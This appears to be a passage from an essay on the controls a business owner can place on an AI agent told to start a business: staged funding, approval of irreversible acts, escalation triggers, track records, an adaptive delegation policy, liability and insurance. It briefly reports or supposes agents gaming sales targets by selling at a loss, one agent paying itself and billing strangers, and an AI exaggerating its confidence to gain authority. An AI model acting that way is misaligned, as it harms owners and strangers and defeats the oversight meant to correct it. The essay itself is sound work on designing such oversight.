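Without stages, the owner would put in the full $10,000. But with stages, the owner also stops funding 36 per cent of good businesses, because a good business passes both targets only 64 per cent of the time. Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how common good businesses are. The calculation also treats the two results as independent, but a Christmas rush could help a bad shop pass both.

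The agent may also be able to meet a sales target by selling at a loss. If a poster costs $8 to print and post, the agent could sell 40 of them for $2 each, lose $240 and unlock $3,000. Or it could pay itself, as one of Bottleneck Labs' agents did. Targets based on profit per order are harder to fake, especially if the owner checks the bank records. However, sales targets don't work for businesses that can't start small. A shop that needs a $4,000 printer before it can sell anything will never reach one on $1,000.

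### Approval by how hard an act is to undo

Owners often require approval for any payment above a certain size. Bank of America takes a stricter view of consumer accounts and believes a person should approve any money that leaves one, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Such a requirement is easy to enforce, but it would delay the purchase of a $5 roll of tape while still letting an agent email 5,000 people without approval. A reversibility rule instead bases approval on how hard an act would be to undo.

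| Act | What undoing it takes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change a price on the website | Change it back | Agent decides |
| Print 20 posters | Write off about $100 | Agent decides |
| Email 5,000 past customers | Impossible | Owner approves |
| Order 1,000 frames that the supplier won't take back | Sell them at a loss | Owner approves |
| Sign a 12-month lease | Pay up to $10,800 | Owner signs |

A delay can make some acts reversible. If the system holds every mass email for 24 hours, the owner can cancel one before anybody reads it.

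The rule can miss harm that builds up in small steps. The owner can write off one batch of 20 posters, but not 200 batches, so the rule needs a running total. The owner also has to decide in advance which acts are hard to undo, because an agent that gets this wrong will misjudge when to ask.

Approval itself can introduce errors. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which each decision-maker in a chain may correct earlier mistakes or add new ones. The best order depends on the ratio of those two chances, and the people or agents with the highest ratio should decide last. Suppose the owner catches 30 per cent of the agent's bad proposals but also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. If the agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the error rate after approval is

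0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 11.5 per cent

The owner's approval has made the decisions slightly worse. Approval reduces the number of errors only if the agent is wrong more than about one time in seven. This arithmetic counts all errors equally, but wrongly approving a lease can cost far more than wrongly rejecting one, which is a good reason to keep approval for acts that are hard to undo.

### Stopping on low confidence or on events

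An escalation rule requires the agent to stop and ask when a condition is met. The condition can be the agent's own doubt, as in Matsnev's tests with incomplete household requests. The next table shows how often two models asked for clarification at different thresholds of doubt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Incomplete requests GPT-5.1 asked about | Incomplete requests DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked about |
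|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 98% |

At the same threshold of 0.75, one model asked almost every time and the other almost never. At the lowest threshold, nearly half the tasks DeepSeek asked about had been complete to begin with. An owner would therefore have to choose a threshold for each model and test it again after an update. A confidence rule also fails when the agent is confidently wrong, as the coding agents in the last section often were.

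The condition can instead be an event that a separate program detects. The program might stop the agent when a lawyer writes, a payment company blocks the account or refunds pass 10 per cent of sales. It can also stop the agent when sales are unusual. If orders arrive independently and average 20 a week, a rule that stops the agent when weekly orders are below 10 or above 30 will give about one false alarm a year. A new shop doesn't yet know its average, so the owner would have to guess these limits at first.

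Event triggers work even if the agent sees nothing wrong, but somebody has to think of the events in advance. The owner can partly solve this problem by listing permitted actions and requiring the agent to ask before doing anything else. With such a list, Bottleneck Labs' agent would have had to ask before billing strangers, even if nobody had foreseen that it might. But a permitted action, such as selling posters, could still have an unforeseen result, such as a claim from a museum.

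For a new business, I would rely mainly on events as triggers, because the owner can check whether they happened. I would still add low confidence, since the agent may have doubts that no event would reveal.

Regular conversations with the agent do not replace these rules. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that a person can lose oversight in practice even while agreeing with the agent about what is happening. The agent may revise its plan after they discuss it, so their agreement soon goes out of date. The paper is a commentary and reports no experiment, but it suggests that any change to an agreed plan is a useful trigger for stopping the agent.

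### Why track records teach slowly

Employers usually give people more freedom as they prove themselves. With new businesses this takes a long time. Suppose one venture in ten succeeds. Fifteen straight failures then happen with probability

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21 per cent

The fifteen losing businesses in Andon Labs' trial would therefore not be very surprising even if the agents could succeed one time in ten. At that success rate, it takes 29 ventures for the probability that all of them fail to drop below 5 per cent. At two months and $1,000 each, running 29 ventures one after another would take nearly five years and could cost $29,000.

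When successes are rare, one success is stronger evidence of an agent's ability than many failures. Suppose the owner thinks the agent's success rate is equally likely to be one in ten or one in fifty. After fifteen failures, the chance that the rate is one in ten falls from 50 to 22 per cent. One success then raises it to 58 per cent.

These figures hold only if the ventures are independent, which is doubtful if they all use the same model. Suppose that in half of all batches, a shared flaw such as a habit of overpricing makes every venture fail, and that in the other half, each venture has a one-in-five chance of success. The average success rate is still one in ten, but the probability of fifteen straight failures rises from 21 per cent to 52, and the probability of 29 is still 50 per cent. Either run of failures would be strong evidence that the batch has a shared flaw, but weak evidence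 about other models. Andon Labs' fifteen businesses used three models, so they provide less evidence about AI agents in general than they would have if each had used a different model.

An agent's track record can also go out of date. Lou and colleagues point out that updates, new instructions, new tools and stored memories can change how an agent decides. If an agent was updated two months ago, an owner who has watched it for two years may have only two months of evidence about the current version.

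Pooling the records of many owners would help, but Hadfield and Koh noted in 2025 that AI agents had no registration system like the ones that let people look up a company's past. The owner can also learn faster from daily results, such as delivery times and refunds. After a hundred orders, the owner could tell whether the agent runs a shop competently, but not whether it chooses products well.

### A policy that adjusts the agent's authority

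Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a Bayesian policy that widens or narrows an AI's authority as evidence arrives. It assumes that the organisation already has a tested way of making the decision, called the reference. What the organisation does is a mixture:

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

If α is 0, the AI has no authority, and if α is 1, it has full authority.

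The world is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, such as normal demand and a slump. Suppose that last month the owner put the chance of normal demand at 0.8. Normal demand continues into the next month with probability 0.9, and a slump gives way to normal demand with probability 0.3. Before any new evidence, the chance of normal demand this month is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The AI then reads the news and puts 0.3 on normal demand and 0.7 on a slump. The policy multiplies these figures by the earlier ones and rescales them:

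(0.3 × 0.78) / (0.3 × 0.78 + 0.7 × 0.22) ≈ 0.60

The policy uses the new belief to calculate a danger score, which Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the belief is, from 0 to 1, D measures how far it has moved since last month, and C is the expected loss. If a slump would cost $10,000 and normal demand nothing, the score rises from about 1,440 for a steady belief of 0.8 to about 4,240 now. The policy counts this score against giving the AI authority, so a higher score tends to reduce α. The policy also depends on expected returns, other risks, the cost of intervening and the effect on later decisions.

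The danger score can wrongly fall when the news is very bad. If the owner becomes 99 per cent sure of a slump and stays that sure, H is close to zero and the score falls to about 800, well below its value when a slump seemed unlikely. Dixon's separate penalty for operational risk might still catch this case.

Dixon tested the policy in simulated markets. The next table gives average yearly growth over 500 runs for each kind of AI.

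| Simulated AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad throughout | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Good throughout | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Compared with letting the AI decide alone, the policy raised annual growth by 8.1 percentage points when the AI was fragile and lowered it by 2.8 when the AI was good. If those were the only two possibilities, the policy would give higher average growth as long as the chance of a fragile AI was above about 26 per cent. An owner deciding whether to use the policy therefore needs at least a rough estimate of that chance.

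Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules. The policy ranked first in three of four settings and second in the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor. But the scoring was based on the same goals the policy was designed to pursue. On risk-adjusted investment returns, its average rank only tied with that of a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

The results were less encouraging in a replay of past market data. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised the AI's average authority from 26 to 76 per cent, as intended. But the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

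In another test, Dixon changed only the confidence figure that the AI reported, and the AI's authority did not change. That is sensible, but the calculation still uses the AI's probabilities for the hidden states. In the example, an AI that reports a 95 per cent chance of normal demand instead of 60 per cent lowers the danger score from about 1,000 to about 20. An overconfident AI could therefore gain authority by exaggerating. Dixon's policy also measures reliability from past results, which might correct for this, but a new business has few results to use.

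The policy's main weakness under unmeasurable uncertainty is that its designer must know beforehand the possible states, the chances of moving between them and the loss in each. If the chance that normal demand continues could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95, the updated chance of a slump could be anywhere from 34 to 67 per cent. The museum's claim is not among the states. A new shop also has no tested reference to fall back on, and its owner can't take on only 40 per cent of a lease. The policy is much better suited to a fund that already has a working model and divides its money among familiar assets than to an agent told to start a business.

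### Who bears the losses

Knight thought that whoever chooses the decision-maker bears the consequences, and current rules mostly put an agent's financial losses on its owner. It is less clear who is liable when the agent harms somebody else. Hadfield and Koh explain that agency law normally makes principals liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. That works poorly for an instruction as broad as "make money", because it is hard to say which acts fall outside it. Few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, so the victim of a strange decision may struggle to find anyone who has to pay. Hadfield and Koh discuss one solution, which is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does.

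Banks have started to set out in their customer terms who is responsible for what an agent does. In November 2026, Citibank began treating everything that an outside company's agent does with a customer's permission as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. JPMorgan Chase and PNC had already changed their terms. PYMNTS reports that regulators are examining whether banks are being unfair to customers (*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

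In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers. But Beliūnas (2026) warns in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that sharing a password with an agent can shift the loss to the customer. The regulation covers only personal and household accounts, so it would not protect the poster shop's business account.

The European Union's new product liability directive does little to help owners recover lost money. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, but five days before that date Austria's government had not yet sent its law to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The directive treats software as a product, so a company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand is liable for harm that a defect causes to people, even if it was not at fault. No contract can remove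 this liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the liability covers injuries, psychological harm and the destruction of data not used for work, but not purely financial losses.

If a defect makes the agent delete files, the owner could claim under the directive for family photographs but not for the shop's customer records. If the defect makes the agent spend $10,000 on unsellable posters, the directive gives the owner no claim. The owner could still sue the provider for breach of contract, but providers' terms often limit their liability. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

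Insurance covers only some of the losses an AI agent can cause. A general liability policy pays for injuries, property damage and some other claims by third parties, so it would not cover the losses of an unprofitable poster shop, whoever ran it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so cover for harm that an agent does to others can depend on the insurer. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a specialist policy with Lloyd's underwriters for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy needs a measurable standard of performance, which is possible for a chatbot's rate of correct answers but much harder for an agent's choice of business, for the same reasons that Knightian uncertainty is hard to insure. An owner should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy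 covers contracts and payments made by an AI agent.

### The case against tight limits

Every limit in this section can also prevent good decisions. Kiesling writes on Knowledge Problem that the best agent is "the one you do not have to watch", because constant oversight defeats the purpose of delegating. Human involvement may also make the agent's work worse. In a fact-checking experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite, handing the task entirely to AI gave better results than combining AI with people. But fact-checking has right answers, so the result is weak evidence about choosing a business.

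The objection is stronger when the owner wants the agent to discover something. The most valuable ideas may be ones the owner would never have thought of, and an owner who has to approve each idea may reject those first because they look like mistakes. A list of permitted actions has the same effect. If it covers only posters, the agent can't follow up when customers start asking about the frames.

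A loss cap hinders discovery much less, and can even help it. An owner who splits $10,000 into ten trials of $1,000 can test ten ideas instead of one. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. The agent can still try strange ideas under the cap, as long as each one costs no more than $1,000 to test.

An owner who wants new ideas should therefore set strict limits on the total loss and on acts that are hard to undo, but fairly loose limits on what the agent tries. For example, the owner could let the agent spend up to $50 testing any product that it can withdraw the next day. The owner would need at least one more rule, because the agent could send invoices to strangers for less than $50.
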